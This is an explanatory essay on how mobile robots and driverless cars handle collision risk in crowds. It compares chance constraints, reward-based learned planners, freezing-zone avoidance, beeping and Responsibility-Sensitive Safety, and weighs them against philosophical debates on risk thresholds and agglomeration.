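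More exact estimates can be dangerous when a forecast is very uncertain, because the probability spreads over so much floor that the person is unlikely to be at any particular spot. With a standard deviation of 2 metres in the example above, the exact risk is only 4.4 per cent even at the person's most likely position. A planner with a 5 per cent limit could therefore send the robot straight there. The half-plane bound would put the risk at 62 per cent and keep the robot away. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) call this effect probability dilution in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, and warn that a planner that overestimates the uncertainty of its forecasts may freeze or, in extreme cases, behave unsafely.

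### Three limits in simulation

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, a 2023 study from Delft University of Technology, tried both a looser and a more exact collision limit. Its planner draws random samples of where each pedestrian might be and turns each sample into a straight line that the robot may not cross. Drawing more samples gives a lower collision limit. The robot can't cross any of the lines, even those from unlikely samples, so the real risk of its plan is usually far below the limit.

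The researchers ran three copies of this planner side by side, with limits of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. They calculated the risk of each finished plan by adding up the probability that a pedestrian would be within touching distance of the robot. Of the plans with a calculated risk below 5 per cent, the robot followed the one from the planner with the loosest limit.

In the simulations, the robot aimed to drive at 2 metres per second among six or ten pedestrians who walked at about 1 metre per second and did not react to it. In one version, the pedestrians kept to a steady direction apart from random noise. In the other, they could also turn and walk diagonally. The researchers counted the robot as temporarily frozen if it came to a standstill and took more than 2 seconds to start accelerating again. With ten pedestrians and 100 runs per setting, the results were:

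| Pedestrians | Collision limit | Temporary freezing | Collisions | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steady direction | 5% | 21% | 0% | 18.9 |
| Steady direction | 10% | 18% | 2% | 18.0 |
| Steady direction | 20% | 8% | 3% | 16.4 |
| Steady direction | All three, checked against 5% | 10% | 0% | 16.7 |
| May turn diagonally | 5% | 13% | 1% | 18.3 |
| May turn diagonally | 10% | 12% | 6% | 17.8 |
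| May turn diagonally | 20% | 8% | 8% | 15.9 |
| May turn diagonally | All three, checked against 5% | 6% | 2% | 16.1 |

Doubling the limit from 5 to 10 per cent made little difference to freezing and saved less than a second. Collisions rose from none to two in one version and from one to six in the other. The 20 per cent limit reduced freezing much more, but the robot also hit people more often. Differences of two or three runs in a hundred could easily be due to chance.

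The combined planner was nearly as fast as the one with the 20 per cent limit and had fewer collisions. It followed that planner's commands more than 80 per cent of the time, because plans made under its nominal 20 per cent limit usually had a calculated risk below 5 per cent. With six pedestrians in the steady version, the combined planner's freezing rate was 5 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the strictest planner. So the robot could gain most of the speed of a looser limit by measuring its risks more accurately.

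The simulations favoured better measurement because the planner had an accurate description of how the simulated people moved. The researchers also tried the method on a real robot, but with only two people crossing a road in front of it, not a crowd. The robot finished in 7.8 seconds with a highest calculated risk of 4.2 per cent.

### More exact planners since 2023

Three of the same researchers helped develop a replacement, which Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*. They criticise earlier planners for calculating the risk from each person separately, which works less well as more people affect the path. Their planner instead estimates the chance of hitting anyone at each moment.

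The planner compares several hundred candidate paths at once. With 400 paths of 20 steps each, it needs 8,000 collision probabilities every time it replans. To save work, it scatters random points over the floor, estimates how likely people are to be at each point, and reuses the points for every path. When checked against an exact calculation, its estimates wrongly put a path below the collision limit less than 2 per cent of the time.

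Trevisan and colleagues report that the planner reduces freezing and improves safety, and that it outperformed the earlier Delft planner and two others. But its limit is less strict than it looks. The planner takes a weighted average of all the paths, penalizing those above the limit so heavily that they hardly count. If half of the good paths pass a person on the left and half on the right, the average can go straight through the person. The researchers accept this because the robot takes only the first small step before planning again. If the robot already exceeds the limit, the planner still looks for the least risky way out instead of declaring the problem infeasible.

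Serfling and colleagues also allow for errors in the robot's estimate of its position. Their simulated robot had to travel 36 metres along a corridor with few landmarks and many moving pedestrians. In very cluttered conditions, their planner's success rate was nearly 28 per cent higher than that of established planners of the same type.

They also test whether the planner's probabilities are right. One measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a collision and 0 for no collision. A prediction of 10 per cent scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if there is a collision. The scores are averaged over many predictions, and a lower average is better. Without this kind of check, engineers who choose an ε of 5 per cent don't know what risk they have accepted.

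Other engineers use conformal prediction, which sets the size of the region around each forecast from the errors of earlier forecasts. If 95 of the last 100 forecasts were within 0.8 metres of the person's actual position, the planner might draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around the next one. This method doesn't assume that errors follow a particular mathematical curve. But avoiding a 95 per cent region can still be much more cautious than a 5 per cent limit on collisions requires, as the table of distances shows.

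*CoCoNav* (2026) uses these regions as penalties in one stage of its planner, so that stage works more like the cost λ than the limit ε. It does not treat the resulting plan as certified safe. Measures of success also vary. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* counts a timeout only when the robot fails to reach its goal within 50 seconds. A robot could therefore stand still for half a minute, fifteen times the Delft study's threshold for freezing, and still succeed.

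### Twenty people at 0.4 per cent each

A path past twenty people might carry a 0.4 per cent risk of hitting each of them. If the risks are independent, the total is:

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰ ≈ 7.7%

The path satisfies a limit of 1 per cent per person but breaks a limit of 5 per cent in total. With the same risk for each person, the effect of crowd size is:

| People near the path | Highest risk to any one person | Total risk of hitting someone |
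|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 13 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 18.2% |

Under the total limit, the robot may pass twelve people but not thirteen, even if nobody has moved closer to it. To pass twenty, it would have to reduce the risk to each person to about 0.26 per cent by leaving more space around them, but a larger crowd leaves less space available. A total limit can therefore freeze a robot in a crowd even if every estimate is exact. A per-person limit avoids this, but it lets the total risk rise with the size of the crowd.

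The risk check in the 2023 Delft study used the highest risk from any one pedestrian at any one moment. A plan with a 4 per cent risk of hitting each of ten people would therefore pass, although the total risk could be 34 per cent. The 2025 planner instead limits the total risk at each moment.

### Two skiers and one rifle

The threshold view in ethics faces the same issue when Smith and Jackson add a second skier, who threatens another ten people with a separate avalanche. Suppose an absolute constraint forbids shooting anyone who is more than 5 per cent likely to be innocent, and each skier is 4 per cent likely to be innocent. The threshold view permits each shot on its own, since it would save ten lives. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 7.8 per cent, so the view seems to forbid shooting both.

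That looks inconsistent. If it is right to shoot each skier whatever happens to the other, it should be right to shoot both. Philosophers call this principle agglomeration. Huemer includes the words "whether or not" to exclude cases such as a bomb that is safe if someone cuts one of two wires but explodes if they cut both. The skiers' case is different because neither shot affects the other.

A supporter of the threshold could accept the result and apply the limit to whole series of acts. Huemer replies that this would rule out almost any system of criminal justice in a large society. If the limit were 5 per cent and courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would still exceed the limit after little more than a thousand convictions.

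It is also unclear whose acts belong in the series. If every court's verdicts count, each conviction reduces the risk of error allowed in the next. If each juror has a separate total, a juror who has already convicted one doubtful defendant needs stronger evidence than a fellow juror who has not. A robot with a total limit for the day would have the same problem. After passing twelve people at 0.4 per cent each, it would have to stop, while an identical robot that had not yet passed anyone that day could go past the thirteenth.

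### What each person can object to

Some defenders of the threshold view reply to Smith and Jackson that each skier can object only to his own risk, a 4 per cent chance of being killed though innocent. Neither skier faces the combined 7.8 per cent chance. If the constraint exists to protect individuals, the combined chance does not violate it, and shooting both is as permissible as shooting each. This individualist reply corresponds to a per-person collision limit.

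It also explains how a society can run courts that will certainly convict some innocent people, since no particular citizen has to face a high risk of wrongful punishment.

But Huemer finds two difficulties with this approach. The first is that separate acts may endanger the same person. If a nurse passes the robot fifty times a day, with a 0.4 per cent chance of a collision each time, she has an 18 per cent chance of a collision that day, even though every pass satisfies the limit. To protect her, a per-person limit would need to cover a whole day or career, and the planner would need to recognise her and keep a record of the earlier risks.

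Huemer's second difficulty concerns large numbers of victims. He imagines a soldier in a just war who accepts at most a 10 per cent risk of violating any one person's rights. The soldier can end the war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can also end it by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying it with a nuclear missile, which would kill a million innocent people. Each person in the ten cities has only a 10 per cent chance of being killed, so the per-person limit permits the missile but forbids the shot.

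In a milder choice of this kind, a robot has one path with a 1.1 per cent risk of hitting one person and another with a 0.9 per cent risk of hitting each of fifty people. A 1 per cent limit per person excludes the first path and permits the second, though the second has about a 36 per cent risk of hitting at least one person.

A planner could combine a per-person limit, to protect anyone in a particularly dangerous position, with a total limit, to stop small risks from adding up. With limits of 1 per cent per person and 5 per cent in total, though, the robot would again stop at the thirteenth person. A total limit makes sense if the aim is for the robot to hardly ever hit anyone, while a per-person limit makes sense if each pedestrian has a separate claim to protection that doesn't grow stronger because other people are nearby.

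### One choice or several

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney keeps the threshold but applies it to each choice separately. On this view, which he calls Minimalism, the rifleman chooses whether to shoot the first skier and whether to shoot the second. If both choices are permissible, so is carrying out both, whatever their combined risk.

Smith and Jackson describe a harder version in which the rifleman can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney says that the rifleman still has two choices as long as he could also shoot either skier alone. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he has a single choice with a 7.8 per cent risk, which exceeds the 5 per cent threshold, so he may not shoot. Tarsney admits it is extremely counterintuitive that the rifleman may shoot both with one bullet only if he could have shot them separately.

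Tarsney thinks absolutists can't avoid such a drawback, and argues this in small steps. If someone may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten lives, then a thousand people may each take such a risk. One person may surely also take it a thousand times over a lifetime, unless she has a "moral risk budget" that runs out. She may then take all thousand risks at once, then by pressing a single button, and then as a single choice. By now she is almost certain to kill somebody. Two more steps lead to knowingly killing ten named people to save 10,000, which an absolutist must forbid. Tarsney thinks the least implausible step to reject is the one from many choices to a single choice.

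Minimalism would seem to require a planner to limit the total collision risk within each path, but not across successive paths. A robot going through a gap between two people can't pass one without passing the other, so going through the gap is one choice. If it meets the same two people a minute apart, it has two choices. But engineers decide how far ahead the robot plans. Five separate one-second plans may each satisfy a limit that a single five-second plan through the same crowd would break. It is hard to see why pedestrians should get less protection because the robot plans in shorter stretches.

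### What could justify a particular limit

Even if philosophers settled what the threshold applies to, they would still have to say where it lies. Tarsney asks why an act should be entirely acceptable at a 27 per cent risk of breaking a promise and strictly forbidden at 28 per cent.

His answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste for risk. It uses stochastic dominance: one option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, a man has tickets for a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise matters more than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any dull afternoon. If p is the probability that he promised, painting gives him a chance p of keeping a promise, while the game gives him at best a good afternoon, with probability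 1 − p. Painting therefore dominates once p reaches 50 per cent, and he ought to paint.

This justifies having a threshold, but one that is far too high for many purposes. Tarsney agrees that a judge shouldn't feel free to punish someone who is 49 per cent likely to be innocent, and nobody would want a delivery robot with a 49 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian. He treats 50 per cent as a starting point that a stricter principle could lower. He also argues that if people are uncertain enough about what else is at stake, the threshold can fall arbitrarily close to zero. It can then also vary with how burdensome it is to comply and, on some versions, with how serious the wrong is.

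Engineers could instead set the limit by working backwards from the number of collisions they are prepared to accept. Suppose a hospital will tolerate one collision a year, and its robot passes 200 people a day, or 73,000 a year. The average risk per person then has to be about 1 in 73,000, or 0.0014 per cent. The limit for each encounter could be higher if most encounters fell well below it. The 2023 Delft study left the question of how to set the limit to future work.

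The hospital would still have to explain why it accepts one collision a year and not two. It could say how useful the deliveries are, how badly a collision is likely to hurt someone, and how often hospital porters bump into people now. These are sensible reasons, but using them means weighing harms against benefits, which an absolute constraint was meant to rule out. If the robot started carrying urgent blood samples, the same reasoning would support a higher ε.

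## Robots that avoid crowds, learn from rewards or ask people to move

When a hospital bases its collision limit on how useful the deliveries are, it weighs the risk to pedestrians against the benefits. Engineers can also build that weighing into the planner by rewarding it for reaching its destination and penalising it for collisions. Other engineers try to avoid the choice between moving and waiting by designing robots that ask people to let them through or steer clear of places where they would get stuck.

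### Steering round the place where the robot would freeze

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that predicts where people are about to hem the robot in and steers it away while it still has room to turn.

A camera tracks the people in a square area ahead of the robot. The software first picks out those who could box it in. They include anyone crossing towards the robot's line of travel at a steep enough angle, anyone coming straight at it, and anyone moving more slowly than the robot. The software ignores the others, such as someone on the right who is walking briskly further to the right. It then predicts where each of the people it has picked out will be after a short interval Δt:

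future position = present position + velocity × Δt

Finally, it draws a boundary around the predicted positions, as if stretching a rubber band around them. The researchers call the enclosed area the "potential freezing zone". If only one person could block the robot, the zone is a circle around that person.

Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second and its software predicts positions two seconds ahead. One person is standing 3 metres in front of the robot. Two others are 1.5 metres ahead, one 3 metres to the left and one 3 metres to the right, walking towards each other at 1 metre per second. Nobody is closer than 3 metres yet, but in two seconds the robot would be a metre from the standing person, with the other two closing in just behind it. That position is inside the zone, so the software turns the robot now.

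The robot compares two possible turns and picks the smaller. One would take it just outside the zone, as close as possible to the direction of its goal. The other would point it at the current position of the nearest of these people. Since that person will have walked on by the time the robot arrives, the robot passes behind them. The turn also has an upper limit so that the camera doesn't lose sight of everyone nearby.

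To measure freezing, the researchers had one simulated pedestrian walk up to the robot and stop in front of it. They counted the robot as frozen if it got stuck or swung back and forth for more than 10 seconds. Frozone never froze. The three planners they compared it with froze in every trial when the pedestrian started 3 metres away, and in 81 to 100 per cent of trials at 4 metres. When the pedestrian crossed the robot's path instead, Frozone always passed behind, while the others tried to cut in front.

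In tests with more people, the researchers reported successful trips and travel times:

| Test | Success, Frozone | Success, other planners | Time, Frozone (s) | Time, other planners (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corridor with 15 people | 60% | 10–40% | 31.3 | 32.0–35.4 |
| Crossing a stream of people | 80% | 40–60% | 29.1 | 31.9–39.2 |
| 5 people moving at random | 60% | 60–70% | 32.8 | 31.3–33.3 |
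| 10 people moving at random | 80% | 20–80% | 32.2 | 30.0–33.8 |

The detours added little or no time to the robot's trips, at least in the successful runs that these averages cover. But the robot still failed in 40 per cent of the corridor runs, and the freezing rates come only from the tests with one pedestrian.

Frozone depends on the robot having somewhere else to go. If a crowd fills a hospital corridor, the only detour may be another corridor. Above one person per square metre, the software stops using the zone and switches to a learned planner. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that they can't prevent freezing altogether without people's cooperation.

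People with strict moral rules can use the same tactic. Someone who thinks promises are absolutely binding can make fewer of them, and so rarely face two that conflict. This leaves the rule intact but can limit the person's own plans, just as avoiding crowds can hold up a robot's delivery and affect whoever is waiting for it. Avoidance works less well against the paralysis objection, because a ban on every risk still applies to a driver who chooses the road with the fewest pedestrians.

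### A reward instead of a limit

Other engineers let the planner, usually a neural network, learn by trial and error in a simulated crowd, a method called reinforcement learning. Over many thousands of simulated trips, the planner tries out movements, receives a numerical reward based on what happens, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward. Collisions reduce the reward, but no collision limit rules out any paths.

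Nishimura and Yonetani (2020), in *L2B*, use a reward of this kind. Their robot can also beep at people, but without the beeping the reward is:

- 1 − 0.1 × t/T for reaching the goal after t seconds, where T is the time limit
- −0.25 for hitting someone
- −0.5 × (0.2 − d) for each time step in which the gap to the nearest person, d, is less than 0.2 metres
- 0 otherwise

From these numbers we can work out how much risk the planner should take. Suppose the time limit is 25 seconds. The robot can set off now and arrive after 10 seconds, which is worth 0.96, or wait for a safe opening and arrive after 15 seconds, which is worth 0.94. If setting off now carries a collision probability p and involves no near passes, it has the higher expected reward when

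(1 − p) × 0.96 − p × 0.25 > 0.94

Rearranging gives p < 0.02/1.21, or about 1.7 per cent. Below that risk, moving beats waiting.

If the crowd is so persistent that a robot that waits will never arrive, waiting is worth 0 instead of 0.94. Moving is then better whenever p < 0.96/1.21, or about 79 per cent, so the planner should set off even if it will probably hit someone.

An obvious response is to raise the collision penalty, but no single penalty works like a fixed limit:

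| Collision penalty | Highest risk worth taking to save 5 seconds | Highest risk worth taking if waiting means never arriving |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 79% |
| 1.04 | 1% | 48% |
| 95 | 0.02% | 1% |

With a penalty of 1.04, the robot accepts a risk of up to 1 per cent to avoid losing five seconds, but up to 48 per cent to avoid losing the whole trip. Raising the penalty to 95 lowers the limit for the whole trip to 1 per cent, but the robot then refuses even a 1 in 4,000 risk to save five seconds, so it will mostly wait in ordinary traffic.

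The real planner also discounts later rewards, so it favours speed more than this. With Nishimura and Yonetani's settings, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every second of delay. Arriving in 10 seconds is worth 0.33, and arriving in 15 seconds is worth 0.19. If a collision would happen two seconds after setting off, the original penalty of 0.25 would justify a collision risk of up to 26 per cent to save five seconds. A single time step 10 centimetres from somebody on the way would lower that figure to about 19 per cent.

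These sums show only which risks the reward encourages. A trained planner doesn't do them. It has learned which movements tended to earn high rewards in training, and it may have learned this badly.

### One learned planner in different crowds

In their 2020 comparison, Trautman and Patel tested a learned planner called SARL on pedestrian recordings from ETH Zurich. As in Trautman's earlier test, the planner took the place of one recorded pedestrian at a time.

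Over 181 runs of about 10 metres, SARL's routes were slightly shorter on average than those of the pedestrians it replaced, and it showed no tendency to freeze. But in 17 per cent of the runs it came within 21 centimetres of somebody, closer than any two people in the recording came to each other. Trautman and Patel's own planner, a newer version of interacting Gaussian processes, came that close in 5 per cent. Trautman and Patel concluded that SARL's collision rate was too high for use among real people. In the slides for their conference talk, they add that an older learned planner, CADRL, froze.

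SARL could freeze too, depending on the crowd it was trained in. When Trautman and Patel trained it in a narrow corridor with 15 simulated people, its route was more than a quarter longer than the pedestrian's in 71 per cent of runs, and nearly 24 times as long in the worst run. When they trained it in the same corridor with only five people, it came too close to somebody in 21 per cent of runs. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) covers SARL trained in seven settings and reports the same pattern. SARL froze after dense training and collided in 34 per cent of runs after sparse training. Presumably a planner trained in a packed corridor learns that going forward usually ends badly, while one trained among a few people never learns what to do in a crowd.

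So engineers can't tell from a planner's reward how it will behave. With a chance constraint, they at least know how much risk they meant to allow, even if the planner estimates that risk wrongly.

The people in the recordings couldn't step aside, so some of SARL's near misses might not have happened with live pedestrians. Simulations, on the other hand, can make a robot look safer than it is. SARL's designers recorded no collisions in theirs, which Trautman and Patel attribute to simulated people who were too ready to get out of the way.

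### Learned planners in 2026

Newer learned planners can get through crowds with very little freezing, but they still hit people in simulation.

*TASC* gives its robot 50 points for reaching the goal and takes away 50 for a collision. It also takes away 50 if the robot runs out of time. Leaving aside the smaller rewards along the way, a robot that would otherwise run out of time should accept a path with a 90 per cent chance of collision, since that path is worth −40 on average and waiting is worth −50. (The training method softens this somewhat, because it treats a run that times out as if it could have continued.)

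The researchers ran 10,000 simulated trips for each crowd size, in a room 10 metres square where people kept crossing in the middle:

| Pedestrians | Reached the goal safely | Hit a pedestrian | Ran out of time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 93.4% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 89.2% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the remaining failures were collisions with walls.

In tests with ten pedestrians, the person was closing the gap faster than the robot in 78 per cent of collisions. The simulated people steered round the robot if they noticed it, but never slowed down for it. When the researchers added a rule that stopped the robot whenever a collision might be less than two seconds away, the collision rate with ten pedestrians rose to 30.9 per cent and the timeout rate to 14 per cent, because people walked into the stationary robot.

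Real pedestrians would surely do this less often, and the researchers think a temporary stop is the safer failure around people. They consider the collision rate the more important result for anyone planning to use the robot. To lower it, they want to simulate pedestrians who give way realistically and to replace the reward weight with an explicit constraint on collisions.

Zhang and colleagues tested much denser crowds, with up to 21 people in an area 3 metres square. In the densest crowds, their robot reached its goal without touching anyone in 86 per cent of trips, compared with about 10 per cent for SARL and 75 per cent for a geometric planner that knew everyone's exact position and velocity. Their robot spent less than 1 per cent of its time almost stationary. It reached the goal in nearly every trip, so in most of its failures it hit somebody on the way but still arrived.

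Zhang and colleagues penalise the planner for getting close to people, but reduce this penalty as more people gather round the robot, so that in a crowd it doesn't outweigh the reward for progress. This looks morally odd, because it seems to make each person's space count for less when other people are nearby.

The closeness penalty has little net effect on the total reward for a trip, because the robot loses reward when it approaches people and regains it when it moves away. In theory, such a reward can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, though Zhang and colleagues don't claim that guarantee for a robot that sees only part of the scene. The collision penalty stays the same however many people there are. With 21 people, reducing the closeness penalty raised the share of collision-free trips from 80 to 86 per cent.

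These figures are not a fair basis for ranking the two planners. Zhang and colleagues' crowds were over 20 times as dense, but their robot never had to travel much more than 4 metres, and the simulated people behaved differently. Researchers also measure freezing differently. *TASC* counts trips that run out of time, while *HiCrowd* (2026), another study of dense crowds, counts the share of time steps in which the robot's speed falls to zero.

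Neither *TASC* nor Zhang and colleagues report a test among real pedestrians. The *TASC* researchers ran their planner on a real robot, but the pedestrians it avoided were virtual.

### Beeping at the crowd

Nishimura and Yonetani let their robot beep at people in its way, much as a person in a hurry says "excuse me", and train it to decide when beeping is worthwhile. When the robot beeps in their simulation, people inside a half-circle reaching 1 metre from it move away.

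A robot that could beep for nothing might beep all the time, so each beep with somebody in range changes the reward by

−0.2 × (1 − d)

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest person. A beep at someone half a metre away costs 0.1. Nishimura and Yonetani wanted the robot to lose more for coming too close to people than for beeping at them, but their numbers don't quite do this. At 10 centimetres a beep costs 0.18, while passing silently costs 0.05.

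They describe the robot and the crowd as two players in a social dilemma. Each gains by pushing ahead while the other gives way, but if both push, the crowd jams and everyone is worse off. The penalties for beeping and for close passes are meant to make the robot give way some of the time.

The researchers added beeping to SARL and compared it with the ordinary, silent version in 500 trips for each crowd size:

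| People | Collisions, beeping | Collisions, silent | Timeouts, beeping | Timeouts, silent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 11.8% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 11.6% |

Beeping almost eliminated timeouts. It also halved collisions in the largest crowd, but nearly doubled them with 10 or 15 people. The robot beeped more often as the crowd grew from 5 to 15 people, and less often with 20. With a smaller penalty for beeping, the robot did worse in the largest crowd, possibly because people there had little room to move away.

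This remedy assumes that people can hear the robot, have room to move and are willing to do so. In Nishimura and Yonetani's simulation, people move because a rule makes them. The rule comes from a model of how people in a panic flee from a threat, and the simulated people never learn to ignore the robot.

Asking people to move matters morally because it is normally a way of respecting them. Someone who hears a request and chooses to step aside has in some sense agreed to the inconvenience, which isn't true when a robot merely predicts that they will move. But they have to be able to say no, and a loud beep from a heavy machine that keeps coming is closer to an order than a request.

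Even a polite request inconveniences bystanders. The study reports the robot's collisions, timeouts and travel time, but not how long the beeping delayed other people. If one beep saves the robot five seconds but delays eight people by a second each, the robot's results improve even though people lose more time in total than the robot saves.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A planner that weighs collisions against progress follows the same logic as a cost-benefit justification of risk, on which imposing a risk is acceptable if its expected benefits, summed over everyone, exceed its expected costs. This avoids the paralysis objection because it can permit ordinary risks, such as driving to buy milk.

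Taken literally, though, Nishimura and Yonetani's reward function would be a poor cost-benefit analysis. The reward for a prompt arrival is almost four times the penalty for a collision, whether the robot is carrying blood or food. Nobody running a hospital would accept that trade-off. The numbers make more sense as settings for training a planner than as a judgement about how bad an injury is, but the planner still learns from them.

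Even with better numbers, cost-benefit analysis would face the complaint that it ignores who bears the risk and who gains. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff discuss this complaint in their survey of the philosophical literature on imposing risks. One robot might squeeze past a patient to bring him his own medicine, while another squeezes past him to take lunch to an office upstairs. If the deliveries are equally risky and equally valuable, a cost-benefit analysis treats both robots alike, but the patient could reasonably object only to the second.

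Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that the same people are bystanders at some times and customers at others, so a policy with the greatest total benefit will leave nearly everyone better off in the long run. This is more plausible in a hospital than on a city pavement, where many bystanders are never customers.

Those who gain could also compensate those who lose. But the test economists commonly use requires only that the winners gain enough to be *able* to compensate the losers. It doesn't require them to pay, so a pedestrian with a broken wrist may get nothing even if the company could afford compensation.

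Engineers could instead give more weight to collisions with people who get nothing from the delivery, or who would be badly hurt by a fall. The planner would have to recognise these people, which is difficult and perhaps intrusive. However large the extra weight, a valuable enough delivery could still outweigh the risk of hitting them. McCarthy's account of rights also allows this kind of trade-off, but Hansson's criterion does not.

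Detours compare fairly well with beeping, because when Frozone takes a longer route, the person who waits is the one who wants the delivery. Beeping shifts some of the inconvenience to people who may want nothing from the robot.

A limit on the collision risk to each person only partly addresses the objection. A limit of 1 per cent, for example, stops the planner from exposing anyone to a higher risk to deliver somebody else's lunch. But it allows a 0.9 per cent risk whether the person exposed is the patient whose medicine the robot is carrying or a patient who gains nothing.

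## Driverless cars judged by fault or by acceptable risk

A delivery robot with no acceptable path can usually wait without doing much harm, but a car that stops in moving traffic may be hit from behind. Two proposals would let a car keep driving even though its software can never exclude a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that the car never be at fault for an accident. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp designed an ethical planner that does not let the car expose anyone to more than a maximum acceptable risk if it has a less risky alternative.

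### The surrounded car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. They describe a car on a wide road with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. Any of these could crash into it, and it has nowhere to go, so none of its actions is absolutely safe. To avoid ever being surrounded like this, a car would have to stay off every highway with more than two lanes, which they say amounts to "staying in the parking lot".

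This is the paralysis objection in engineering terms. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts the argument and adds that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision would be both impossible and pointless. Jack Weast, who helped write a later industry standard, recalls in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that some people wanted to require perfect safety, in which case, he says, "AVs would never ship."

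One alternative is to accept some accidents and show that they are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and think the public will want driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that level of safety, a company would need to drive its cars about 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and would have to start again whenever it changed the software.

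RSS draws instead on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which requires people to take reasonable care when they might harm others. A driver who prepared for the worst everyone else could do would never get anywhere, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about one another. RSS turns these assumptions into numbers. A car that follows the RSS rules may still be in an accident, but only if somebody else violates those assumptions.

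Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject a more cautious reading of the law, under which a car may change lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust. Such a car would plan much like Trautman's frozen robot, and they expect it to block traffic.

### How far behind to drive

The simplest RSS rule tells a car how much space to leave behind the car in front. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car needs a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The smallest safe gap is:

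d<sub>min</sub> = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½a<sub>max</sub>ρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + ρa<sub>max</sub>)² / 2b<sub>min</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>² / 2b<sub>max</sub>

If the result is negative, d<sub>min</sub> is zero. The symbols are:

- v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub>, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time
- a<sub>max</sub>, the most the rear car might accelerate while it responds
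- b<sub>min</sub>, the least braking the rear car will then apply
- b<sub>max</sub>, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a<sub>max</sub> 2 m/s², b<sub>min</sub> 4 m/s² and b<sub>max</sub> 8 m/s². Then

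d<sub>min</sub> = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 25.7 metres

The answer depends a good deal on b<sub>max</sub>:

| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Safe gap (m) |
|---|---:|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 |
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 |
| No limit | 39.8 |

With no limit on b<sub>max</sub>, the rear car has to treat the front car as already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say normal traffic could not flow on that assumption. If b<sub>max</sub> is set at 8, a gap of 25.7 metres counts as safe, but the rear car may hit the front car if the front car brakes at 10.

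When the gap falls below d<sub>min</sub>, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a<sub>max</sub> until the response time is over, and must then brake at b<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is already stationary, it must not set off. A car that always does this can't hit the car in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b<sub>max</sub>. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and conclude that no collisions would happen if everybody followed the rules.

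The RSS rules are also designed never to conflict. Each nearby car imposes a limit on how fast the RSS car may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. An RSS car therefore always has a permitted action, unlike the corridor robot in its densest crowd.

A car that follows these rules can still freeze in Trautman's sense. On a residential street, the rules allow for a standing pedestrian setting off in any direction. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², that pedestrian could cover 50 centimetres before stopping. If we assume the same values for a stationary car, it could also cover 50 centimetres. A car with people standing less than a metre away on every side therefore could not move, however likely they were to step aside.

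### From harm to fault

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build the rest of RSS from everyday driving rules. A car must not cut in recklessly, and it must take care where it can't see far. It must give way to someone already in its path, even if its light is green. It must also avoid an accident that someone else's mistake would cause, if it can do so without causing another.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It describes RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively, together with a permission to drive assertively. According to the paper, what counts as aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

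So RSS keeps an absolute constraint but changes it from "never hit anyone" to "never be at fault for hitting anyone". The new rule doesn't involve probability, so it needs no collision limit ε. The driver going out for milk could follow such a rule and still reach the shop.

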